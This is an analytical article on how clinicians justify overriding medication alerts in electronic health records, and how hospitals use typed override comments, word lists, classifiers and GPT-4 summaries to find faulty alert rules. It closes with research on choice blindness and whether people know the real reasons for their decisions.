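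The 15 interaction alerts were accurate by the reviewers' criteria. Most concerned pairs of drugs that prolong the QT interval, such as the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with methadone. Rehr and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have thought these warnings inaccurate because intensive care staff watch their patients so closely. If so, "inaccurate" meant something like "true, but not important here". The researchers did not interview the clinicians, so this explanation is a guess. It also doesn't explain why a doctor who was relying on close observation would not have chosen "Will monitor", which was an available reason.

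The criteria made any other result unlikely. An interaction warning counted as inaccurate only if the harm could not happen, and Rehr and colleagues could offer few examples. One was a warning about combining an antacid tablet with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin when the patient received the ciprofloxacin intravenously. The antacid interferes with absorption only if the patient swallows both.

Poly and colleagues list a larger intensive-care study by the same four researchers and others, in which reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 out of 15 and 82%, because the 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 15 reaches only about 22%. Either Rehr's reviewers applied stricter criteria, or clinicians who call an interaction warning inaccurate make worse decisions than those who give another reason or none. Reviewers would have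 to judge both groups of overrides by the same criteria to find out which explanation is right.

### Earlier doses in Alabama

Masud and colleagues examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital in 2023. They used medication records, rather than reviewing charts one by one, to see whether each patient had already received the drug. Two of them, Colicchio and Cimino, had earlier tried this approach on opioid alerts in *Beyond the override* (2023).

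Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, and their low opinion of them is understandable. In nine out of ten cases, the ordered drug was related to, but not the same as, the drug on the allergy list. More than half of the alerts (56,229) concerned opioids, and the most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea. Opioids often cause itching and nausea even without an allergy. Bates, Zhou and colleagues found in *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems* that only 29.3% of the overridden opioid alerts they studied involved truly immune-mediated reactions.

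For 71,357 of the Alabama alerts (70%), the patient had received the same drug before. The recorded reasons give little hint of this:

| Recorded reason | Share | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction noted, will take precautions | 42.8% | 42,317 |
| Chart Review: No action | 29.1% | 28,782 |
| Essential therapy, will take precautions | 14.8% | 14,631 |
| Order already exists | 2.6% | 2,583 |
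| Not applicable | 2.5% | 2,491 |
| Allergy information not correct | 0.4% | 469 |

The 70% overstates how many patients had tolerated the drug. In 52,776 cases (52% of all alerts), the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. In the other 18,581, the patient had received it only before then, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. Masud and colleagues did not check whether patients reacted to the later doses, so even the 52% may be too high. On the other hand, their records could not include doses from other hospitals.

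These are also percentages of alerts, not of patients, and the 9,111 patients had an average of 11 alerts each. If doctors order the same opioid six times for one patient, they may set off six alerts, and from the second one on, the record may well show an earlier dose. Much of the 70% could therefore be repeats of a warning that a prescriber had already overridden.

Masud and colleagues suggest that prescribers usually knew the patient had tolerated the drug before. If this was the main reason for the overrides, prescribers should have overridden alerts less often when the patient had no record of receiving the drug. But they overrode 98.8% of those alerts, compared with 99.0% when an earlier dose was on record. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

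Prescribers may still have had good reasons to override the alerts in both groups. A patient who once felt sick after codeine can often take another opioid safely, whether or not the hospital has given it before. But the rates would also be nearly identical if prescribers overrode every allergy alert out of habit, a possibility that Masud and colleagues acknowledge.

### Could prescribers have given a better reason?

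The list may not have let prescribers record that a patient had tolerated the drug before, in which case it would be unfair to blame them for not doing so. The nine reasons that Masud and colleagues tabulate cover about 94% of all choices, and none of them is past tolerance. If these are the nine most common reasons, prescribers chose a code for past tolerance at most 469 times, so the code was either absent or almost unused. Only five of the ten organisations that Wright and colleagues surveyed had such a code for interaction alerts.

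Some of the choices that look wrong may also be reasonable. A doctor who went ahead after seeing six uneventful doses of morphine in the chart could sensibly choose "Chart Review: No action". A prescriber who chose "Interaction noted" may have meant the conflict between the drug and the allergy, which Poly and colleagues call a "drug-allergy interaction", even though the phrase seems to answer a different alert. "Will take precautions" could mean ordering an antihistamine to prevent itching. That order would be in the record, but nobody counted how often prescribers placed one.

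A useful test of these reasons is whether they help a reviewer tell which patients had received the drug before. Calling them false would be too strong. Of the alerts, 70% concerned patients with earlier doses, so the odds are 7 to 3 before the reviewer reads the code. If prescribers choose "Interaction noted" equally often for patients with and without earlier doses, the odds stay at 7 to 3. If they choose "Chart Review: No action" three times as often for patients with earlier doses, that code raises the odds to 21 to 3, or about 88%. Masud and colleagues had the data for this comparison but reported the reasons only as totals.

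### Defaults, list order and minimal effort

Doctors at the Alabama hospital gave Masud and colleagues a simpler explanation in informal discussions. They said they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The paper does not identify the default, so it is unclear whether "Interaction noted, will take precautions" was chosen most often for that reason. The paper also does not report how many doctors took part in these discussions.

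Junior doctors in Australia describe something similar. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them from ten hospitals. Many recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest. One had never learned how to answer alerts correctly and said that "you just choose something that makes sense". A reviewer would have trouble telling a reason chosen because it seemed plausible from a sincere answer.

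Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2016), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, argued that override rates are a poor measure of an alert's value, because using them this way assumes that users read the alert and found it irrelevant. The same objection applies to override reasons. A doctor who hasn't read the warning can't have rejected it for the reason on the screen, although she may have considered the allergy before placing the order. Some of Newton's interviewees found alerts useful even when they dismissed them quickly, so a quick dismissal doesn't prove that the doctor gave the matter no thought.

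Sometimes the person who answers the alert did not choose the drug. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, found that on the cardiology wards of an English hospital, the senior doctor who makes the decision often does not see the alert. One of the Australian doctors described entering a drug because "someone's told you to chart that med". Even an honest junior doctor in that position can only guess at the senior doctor's reason. This may also have affected the Boston results, since residents chose "Inaccurate warning" far more often than senior doctors did.

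The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many survey respondents *satisfice*, settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the most accurate one. He expected this to be more common when a question is difficult and when respondents have little ability or motivation to answer it well. When people read a list themselves, satisficing favours the items near the top. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, it tends to favour the last items, which are easiest to remember. Accepting a default takes even less effort, since the respondent only has to leave it alone. Satisficing is likely at an override prompt because the prompt interrupts a busy person who has already made the decision.

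Position cannot be the only influence, though. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the table of override reasons begins with "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which clinicians chose 283 times. They chose the next item, "will order different dose", 11 times, and "will review chart", two places further down, 188 times. If the table follows the order on the screen, many clinicians must have read past the top of the list.

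The same alert also shows that accepting a default can mean little. It preselected the suggested orders, but clinicians who left them selected often did not sign them afterwards. A reason code needs no signature, so a default reason that the clinician did not mean to choose stays in the record.

There is some direct evidence that menu design affects doctors' choices. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) describes a study of 402 US primary care physicians. When the record system suggested two or more alternative treatments, 62% chose a better option, compared with 44% when it suggested only one. But the study varied the number of treatments suggested, not the order of reasons in a picklist. Physicians presumably care more about which treatment a patient gets than about which reason they record, so a picklist's layout could have a larger effect on the reason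 they choose.

No hospital appears to have published an experiment that shuffled override reasons, although it would be cheap to run. The software could give each clinician the same *n* reasons in a different random order. Suppose that a share *c* of selections come from people who click whatever is at the top, and that everyone else finds the reason they want wherever it is. The careful clinicians will find their reason at the top 1/*n* of the time, so the share of all selections that fall on the top item is

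T = c + (1 − c)/n, which gives c = (T − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With eight reasons and 40% of selections going to the first one, *c* is (0.40 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 31%. This estimate would miss anyone who clicks carelessly further down the list. To measure the effect of a default, the hospital could preselect a reason for half the clinicians and compare how often each group records it.

### Sound decisions behind uninformative reasons

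A meaningless reason is weak evidence of a bad decision. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed show that the share of appropriate overrides depends heavily on the type of alert:

| Alert type | Lowest share judged appropriate | Highest share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Dose | 44% | 89% |
| Interaction | 12% | 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 88% |

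These ranges come from the review's table of individual studies and differ from some of those in its abstract. The abstract gives 0% to 95% for interactions. The 0% comes from Rehr's 15 overrides, which all carried the same unusual code and so are weak evidence about interaction overrides in general. The table gives 95% only as an override rate, not as a rate of appropriate overrides. The abstract's low figure for allergy alerts, 63.4%, seems to be the same kind of mistake.

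Even with these corrections, reviewers in different hospitals reached very different results for drug-interaction and kidney-function alerts. For allergy alerts, they agreed that most overrides were sound. This fits the Alabama records, where about half of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received since the allergy was entered. Prescribers there could have been right to override most alerts even if they chose their reasons almost at random.

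The two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* are an exception. Reviewers judged 32 of 36 dose overrides and 31 of 37 interaction overrides appropriate, but only 23 of 37 overrides for allergies already on file and 16 of 37 for newly recorded allergies. The recorded reasons were uninformative and would have been little help in finding this problem, which pharmacists found only by reading the charts.

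Reviewers' judgements seem to identify the riskier overrides. In the larger intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues list, patients had 16.5 definite or possible adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For allergy alerts alone, the figures were 11.5 and 0.6. An allergy override that reviewers judge appropriate is therefore usually safe, even if the recorded reason is useless.

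A specific, plausible reason does not guarantee safety either. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin, which can cause flushing and a rash. The prescriber overrode the alert because the patient had taken the drug before without an allergic reaction. The patient then developed a patchy rash, and the reviewers judged the override inappropriate. The stated reason may well have been true, since Masud and colleagues point out that vancomycin can cause a reaction in people who have tolerated it before. They suggest that software that silences alerts for previously tolerated drugs should still show them for drugs like vancomycin.

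## Using typed comments to find broken alerts

Clinicians in the Boston intensive care units rarely chose the code "Inaccurate warning", so it helped identify few of the alerts that needed fixing. Typed comments can help identify more, unless most are nonsense, as they were in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

A student researcher reading through overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, noticed by chance that some comments were angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether the network could use such comments to systematically find faulty best practice advisories, a class of rule-based alert.

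One rule was meant to show an alert for patients on the heart drug digoxin if their potassium was low or nobody had measured it in 90 days. Clinicians wrote comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). The researchers found that the alert also appeared when the potassium field held text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", a laboratory's note that blood cells in the sample had burst. After the network corrected the rule, the alert appeared 474 times a week instead of 977.

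Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, for patients who were not taking one. The comments included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the system listed it under "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule did not check.

### Reading the comments on 120 rules

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert that a user saw. Of these, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of the 120 rules, one researcher compared up to 50 randomly chosen comments with the rule's logic and the patients' records, for a total of 4,868 comments. A second researcher reviewed the findings for each rule, and the two discussed any disagreements. The second researcher's judgement was therefore not independent of the first's, and the researchers report no kappa.

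They called a rule broken if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its stated logic. They called it improvable if it worked as written but didn't account for an important fact in at least one patient's chart. One improvable rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests.

| Verdict | Rules | Share of all 282 rules |
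|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | 22% |
| Improvable | 13 | 5% |
| Sound | 45 | 16% |
| Not examined (fewer than ten comments) | 162 | 57% |

The broken and improvable rules together make up 75 of the 282, or 26.6% (the abstract rounds this down to 26%). A single unwarranted alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so these rules weren't necessarily wrong most of the time.

Aaron and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they did not examine the other 162 rules. The share of faulty rules would stay at 27% if all of those were sound and rise to 84% if all were faulty. Some of the 45 rules counted as sound may also have had faults that did not appear in the sampled comments.

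Comments also almost never reveal that an alert failed to appear. Clinicians can use the override box only to comment on alerts they see, so a rule that fails to warn about a dangerous potassium level attracts no comments. A rule that never produced an alert in those 22 months was not among the 282.

The lower bound applies to the whole period, not to any particular day. Staff may have repaired some rules before others broke, and they had corrected the beta-blocker rule before the researchers investigated it.

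### Three ways to rank the rules

Checking every rule by hand is slow, so Aaron and colleagues tested three automatic ways to rank the rules so that faulty ones would come first. The simplest used comment frequency, the number of comments divided by the number of alerts.

For the second, the researchers compiled a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested irritation. They started with a few likely terms, read the comments containing them, added others they found there, and dropped terms that matched too many calm comments. Each rule's score was the share of its comments that matched the list.

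The third method used a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each category. One researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, without seeing the patients' charts. The program then classified the remaining comments, and each rule's score was the share it classified as worth investigating.

Here is how it would judge a two-word comment, "already taking", with invented numbers. Suppose one in four labelled comments was worth investigating, so the odds start at 1 to 3. "Already" occurs in 30% of the comments worth investigating and 10% of the others, and "taking" in 20% and 10%. The classifier multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each word:

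odds = 1/3 × (0.30 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.10) = 1/3 × 3 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, so the classifier flags the comment. For "patient refused", suppose "patient" is equally common in both groups, while "refused" occurs in 1% of the comments worth investigating and 10% of the others. The odds are then 1/3 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 to 30, so the classifier does not flag it.

The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Already" and "taking" often occur together, so multiplying their ratios partly counts the same clue twice. The real classifier also used pairs of neighbouring words, so it could learn from phrases such as "not on".

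In the table, "faulty" rules include both broken and improvable ones. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
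| Irritated words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

Comment frequency did not help find broken alerts, probably because clinicians also use the comment box to record ordinary exceptions. A flu-vaccine reminder that works as intended can collect hundreds of comments that the patient declined.

The classifier ranked the rules only slightly better than the word list, although it required labelling about 1,200 comments by hand. Pairing each of the 75 faulty rules with each of the 45 sound ones gives 3,375 pairs. The classifier put about 2,490 of these in the right order, and the word list about 2,440.

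Either method would probably be less accurate at another hospital. The researchers seem to have tested the word list on the same comments they used to build it. They could find a fault only if a comment led them to it, so, as Aaron and colleagues acknowledge, the two rankings predict which rules seem worth investigating and only indirectly predict actual faults.

Partners dropped the classifier and had its staff read every comment, since the average one was only 25 characters long. The team that maintains the alerts began receiving a daily email of all new comments, with those that expressed irritation highlighted.

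### A repair that began with one comment

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this daily monitoring at the same Boston network, by then renamed Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The two organisations collected 623,270 override comments. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Clinicians commented on only 1.8% of alerts in Boston and 0.9% at Vanderbilt.

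One of the comments was about an alert warning anaesthetists that a patient having coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the 24 hours before the operation. Someone overrode it and typed that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The monitoring team found in the chart that the patient had received carvedilol twice in those 24 hours. Carvedilol was missing from the rule's list of beta blockers, much as it had been in the earlier Partners rule. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often. If nothing else changed, nearly all of its earlier appearances had been false alarms.

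A single comment was enough here because it made a factual claim the team could check. Reviewing comments took Mass General Brigham's team about an hour of reading per working day, plus up to half an hour of closer clinical review. The 393,444 comments averaged roughly 440 per working day, which left about eight seconds to read each one.

Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts by counting overrides, as Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) did in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. The counts helped the team choose which alerts to investigate but didn't explain the overrides. When overrides of an alert about infection isolation rose sharply that April, technical staff found no error in its logic. The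 team learned only by interviewing clinical and operational staff that the end of universal masking for COVID-19 had contributed. Typed comments might have revealed this sooner, and they can also expose faults in alerts that appear too rarely to stand out in a count.

### What many complaints are evidence of

A comment can help find a fault even if it explains the clinician's reasoning poorly. We can't tell from the comment "You are stupid" why a doctor overrode the beta-blocker alert. She may have known that the patient took carvedilol, or she may have been tired of alerts that morning. But the maintenance team wants to know whether the rule works, and individual motives hardly matter for that if many clinicians object to the rule and several mention carvedilol.

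A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of complaints matters. Suppose clinicians mistakenly claim that the patient already takes the drug in 2% of comments on a sound rule, and make the same claim in 20% of comments on a broken one. If *k* of 50 independent comments make the claim, they multiply the odds that the rule is broken by

(0.20 / 0.02)^k × (0.80 / 0.98)^(50 − k)

Ten such comments multiply the odds that the rule is broken by about three million, and five multiply them by about 11. A single comment divides the odds by about 2,000, because a broken rule should have produced more complaints. That comment may still be worth checking, since the fault may affect only a few patients.

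Comments aren't independent, since one irritated doctor can write the same complaint every day. At Mass General Brigham, people who left comments wrote an average of 11 each. Counting how many different people complain would be safer, but none of the three rankings did this.

Many people can also agree that an alert is wrong and still misidentify the problem. One of the two organisations that Rubins and colleagues describe introduced eight alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Users constantly objected that their patients were not septic. The team concluded that the main problem was the wording, which did not show what had triggered the alerts, so it added each patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results. The alerts appeared as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. The team may have been right, but the paper doesn't report how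 many of the patients had sepsis, so the rules may also have been too sensitive.

### Summaries by a language model

Clinicians at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 override comments in the year to September 2023. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then a leading language model, could summarise such comments. They chose eight alerts, including reminders about flu vaccination, blood-clot prevention and naloxone (an antidote to opioid overdose), and used up to 500 comments for each, for a total of 3,919. They asked GPT-4 to group the reasons for not accepting each alert and give three to five example comments per reason. Two physicians independently wrote their own summaries of the same comments.

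Five decision-support experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5, without being told who or what had written them.

| Quality rated | GPT-4, mean | Physicians, mean | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.176 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.499 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.011 |

The abstract reports that GPT-4's summaries were significantly more complete and more useful, but only the difference in completeness met the study's threshold of P < 0.01. The difference in usefulness was 0.1, which would matter little even if it were significant.

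The experts found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries. Its main weakness was vagueness. The maintenance team can't tell what to fix from its category "specific medical circumstances", but they could act on one physician's comment that an alert recommended the wrong time for a blood test.

The physicians also made mistakes. Comments on the clot-prevention alert included "patient is ambulatory", meaning that the patient was walking around and didn't need the treatment. One physician left this reason out, and the other thought "ambulatory" meant that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, although the alert appeared only for patients in hospital. GPT-4 interpreted the comment correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that people easily miss a category when they read hundreds of comments.

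GPT-4's score for completeness was still only moderate. The experts may also have overlooked some omissions, because they had to know what was in as many as 500 comments to notice a missing topic.

The published summaries list reasons without counts, which is the bigger limitation for finding faults. "Patient already has Naloxone/Narcan prescription" could represent three comments or three hundred, and three hundred would be much stronger evidence that the rule fails to recognise existing prescriptions. The experts didn't see GPT-4's example comments either, because the researchers removed them to match the physicians' format. The study also didn't test whether anyone could use a summary to improve an alert.

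Liu and colleagues estimated that a newer version of GPT-4 could summarise a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17, so cost is not an obstacle.

### Sorting comments into categories

A model that assigned each comment to a category would supply the missing counts. No study published by late 2026 appears to report how well language models agree with people on how to categorize override comments, but there is evidence from similar tasks.

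Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, used comments from a Stanford Hospital alert that warned when a patient was likely to deteriorate. After the alert appeared, doctors and nurses met and recorded why the patient was at risk and what they would do. Staff typed these comments into a box similar to one for override reasons, though they were not explaining an override. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and a human coder each sorted the comments into categories that clinicians had written.

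On a sample of the comments, a plain instruction produced a kappa of 0.67 for reasons and 0.42 for actions. When the researchers also told the model to act as an expert coder and explained where the comments came from, kappa rose to 0.75 for reasons and 0.73 for actions. They then had the model and the human coder discuss their disagreements on a fifth of the comments. On the full set, kappa was 0.76 for 357 reasons and 0.78 for 203 actions.

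The final figures probably overstate agreement somewhat, because the full set included the comments that the two had discussed, and the human coder had refined their reasoning during the discussion. Kappa also depended on the input format. It was about 0.6 to 0.7 when the researchers pasted the comments in as plain text, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when they uploaded them as a spreadsheet.

Finer distinctions may be harder for models to make. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* (2025), three older models sorted complaints into broad domains with a kappa of about 0.6 and into narrower categories with a kappa of 0.52 to 0.57. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how much harm the patient had suffered, it matched the human label in 75% of cases, but kappa was only 0.175. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

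Override comments may be even harder to sort because they are so short. The Stanford comments averaged 106 characters, and those at Partners were about a quarter of that length. "Not on it" could mean that the patient does not take a drug or that the doctor is not on the treatment team. A fair test would have two people and a model sort the same comments, then compare how closely the model agrees with each person to how closely the two people agree with each other.

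### Passwords and patient details

Some clinicians type their passwords into the comment box, and Rubins and colleagues suspect they mistake it for the box where they confirm an order. The team set up a filter to keep likely passwords out of its daily email, but most users of the record system can view override comments in the system itself. Liu and colleagues also removed comments that appeared to contain passwords before giving the rest to GPT-4.

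Patient details are harder to filter out because they are often what makes a comment useful. The bypass team had to open that patient's chart to discover the missing carvedilol. Vanderbilt therefore ran GPT-4 in a protected environment approved for patient information, and Liu and colleagues could not publish the comments. Jeong and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website for the main analysis, but only after checking that no comment identified a patient.

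Some comments are messages meant for colleagues who never receive them. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI scan had a metal implant, clinicians sometimes typed "implant is MRI compatible" or "please discuss with patient". The system did not pass these comments to the radiologists or to the staff who run the scanner. The monitoring team received them the next day but did not have the resources to forward them.

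## Whether people know why they decided

A maintenance team can act on a comment about carvedilol without asking whether it was the writer's real motive. Someone who studies how clinicians decide, or who must judge whether a doctor took a warning seriously, does need to know. A sceptic could argue that override reasons are no help with this:

1. The system asks for the reason after the clinician has made the choice.
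2. People often construct reasons after choosing, and sincerely believe them.
3. Nothing on the screen separates a constructed reason from a real one.
4. Override reasons are therefore post-hoc rationalisations.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true, because "often" does not mean "always". They show only that a reader can't assume a particular entry gives the clinician's actual reason. That would still undermine most research that uses override reasons to explain decisions.

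The claim about timing is only half right, because a doctor who overrides an alert first chooses to order the drug and then chooses to go ahead despite the warning. The request for a reason comes after the first choice but, in systems like Boston's, before the second is final. If the warning makes her check whether the patient took both drugs last year, and she goes ahead because the patient did, she records her reason as she acts on it. But a doctor who dismisses the alert out of habit hardly makes the second choice.

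A doctor who is asked for her reason after ordering a drug may have considered the interaction beforehand, and may simply be remembering what she thought. Experiments can test whether people in her position remember their reasons or construct them when asked.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

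The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described this study in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, where they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They thought that people who have to explain a choice look for a plausible cause and report that. As evidence, they pointed out that when people who had only read a description of an experiment guessed what had influenced the participants, their guesses were much like the participants' own explanations.

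People also said they had been influenced by things that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it had added to the emotional impact, but the groups' average ratings of that impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

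Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that for these studies they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also accepted that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study.

Another of their experiments shows why this is hard to rule out. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". On these averages, half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so their explanations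 may have been correct. The experiment shows that some students overlooked a cause, but it doesn't show which students did.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different, philosophical objection to the stocking study. It argues that sceptics have confused the decision process, the proper object of introspection, with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt finest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. The pair's position would then be an explanatory reason for her choice, while its apparent fineness would still be her motivating reason.

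Given this distinction, the stocking study provides good reason to expect that doctors explaining an override will leave out influences such as the number of alerts they have already seen that morning. It is weaker evidence that a doctor who cites the patient's past tolerance never considered it.

### Explaining a choice they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving a wrong explanation for a choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

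Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned later, the total was no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure *choice blindness*. Many participants explained why they had "chosen" the face in their hands, and some cited features that only this face had, which can't have been why they made their original choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile, but the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling.

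Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. This supports the sceptic's third premise, since even a detailed and confident explanation can be an invention. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading", that people may also have invented their explanations for the choices they really made. The experiment can't settle this, because a true account and an invented one could sound exactly alike.

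Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swapped trials, including most of those they had let pass. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

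The result was weaker in the experiment with faces, which was closer to the original. The 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps and later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they said nothing. This is good evidence that the swaps registered in some way. Grassi and colleagues treat it as conclusive evidence that people noticed, but a pupil can widen without the person being able to say what was wrong.

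People noticing a swap but staying silent can't explain all choice blindness. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues told people to look out for false outcomes, and some still accepted options they had not chosen. The effect is also not limited to choices between faces. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people compared AI-written texts and failed to detect 91% of swapped preferences. In *I once was blind* (2025), McKay, Hall and colleagues used the method to alter religious attitudes.

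People who miss a change to their answer may still remember the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then asked them to explain ratings the researchers had secretly moved by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when they learned of the manipulation and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Many of them apparently remembered more accurate information than they used in their explanations.

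These experiments suggest that false override reasons can arise in two ways. A doctor may rationalise, constructing a reason and believing it. Or she may select a reason she knows was not hers to get past the screen, much as Grassi's silent participants explained pictures they knew they had not chosen. The junior doctor who told Newton and colleagues about choosing "something that makes sense" sounds more like the second case, and she might well give her real reason if asked in confidence.

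No choice-blindness experiment on override reasons appears to have been published by late 2026. Researchers could easily run one with fictional patients. After a session, they could show each doctor a list of her overrides with a few of the reason codes changed, and ask her to explain them. Doctors may notice the changes more often than people judging faces do, because they know more about the subject and the choices matter more, or less often, because a code is easier to forget than a face.

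### Stated and inferred weights in Plymouth

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) tested doctors' accounts of their own prescribing more directly. In 1993, 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth, England, judged 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol. A computer displayed 13 facts about each patient, and the doctor marked on a line from 0% to 100% how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards, the doctors rated how much each fact had influenced them, from 0 to 10, and in which direction. The study compared these ratings with their prescribing judgments.

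The researchers inferred each fact's real influence by regression, a statistical method that estimates how much the ratings change when one fact changes and the others stay the same. A small invented example with two facts and four patients shows the idea:

| Patient | Doctor's likelihood of prescribing |
|---|---|
| No diabetes, no family history of heart disease | 40% |
| Family history only | 42% |
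| Diabetes only | 60% |
| Both | 62% |

Patients with diabetes average 61% and those without it average 41%, so diabetes adds 20 percentage points. Patients with a family history average 52% and the others 50%, so family history adds 2 points. To put different kinds of facts on one scale, the researchers used standardised weights:

weight = effect × (standard deviation of the fact) / (standard deviation of the ratings)

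The standard deviation is 0.5 for a fact that is true of half the patients and about 10 for these four ratings. The weights are therefore about 1.0 for diabetes and 0.1 for family history. If the doctor rates the influence of each fact as 7 out of 10, she has missed a tenfold difference in their weights.

The real doctors did something similar, though the gap was smaller:

| Fact | Median stated influence | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Mean inferred weight | Weight significantly above zero (of 33) |
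|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 9 | 34 | 0.38 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 28 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 28 | 0.09 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 6 | 27 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 6 | 27 | 0.17 | 16 |

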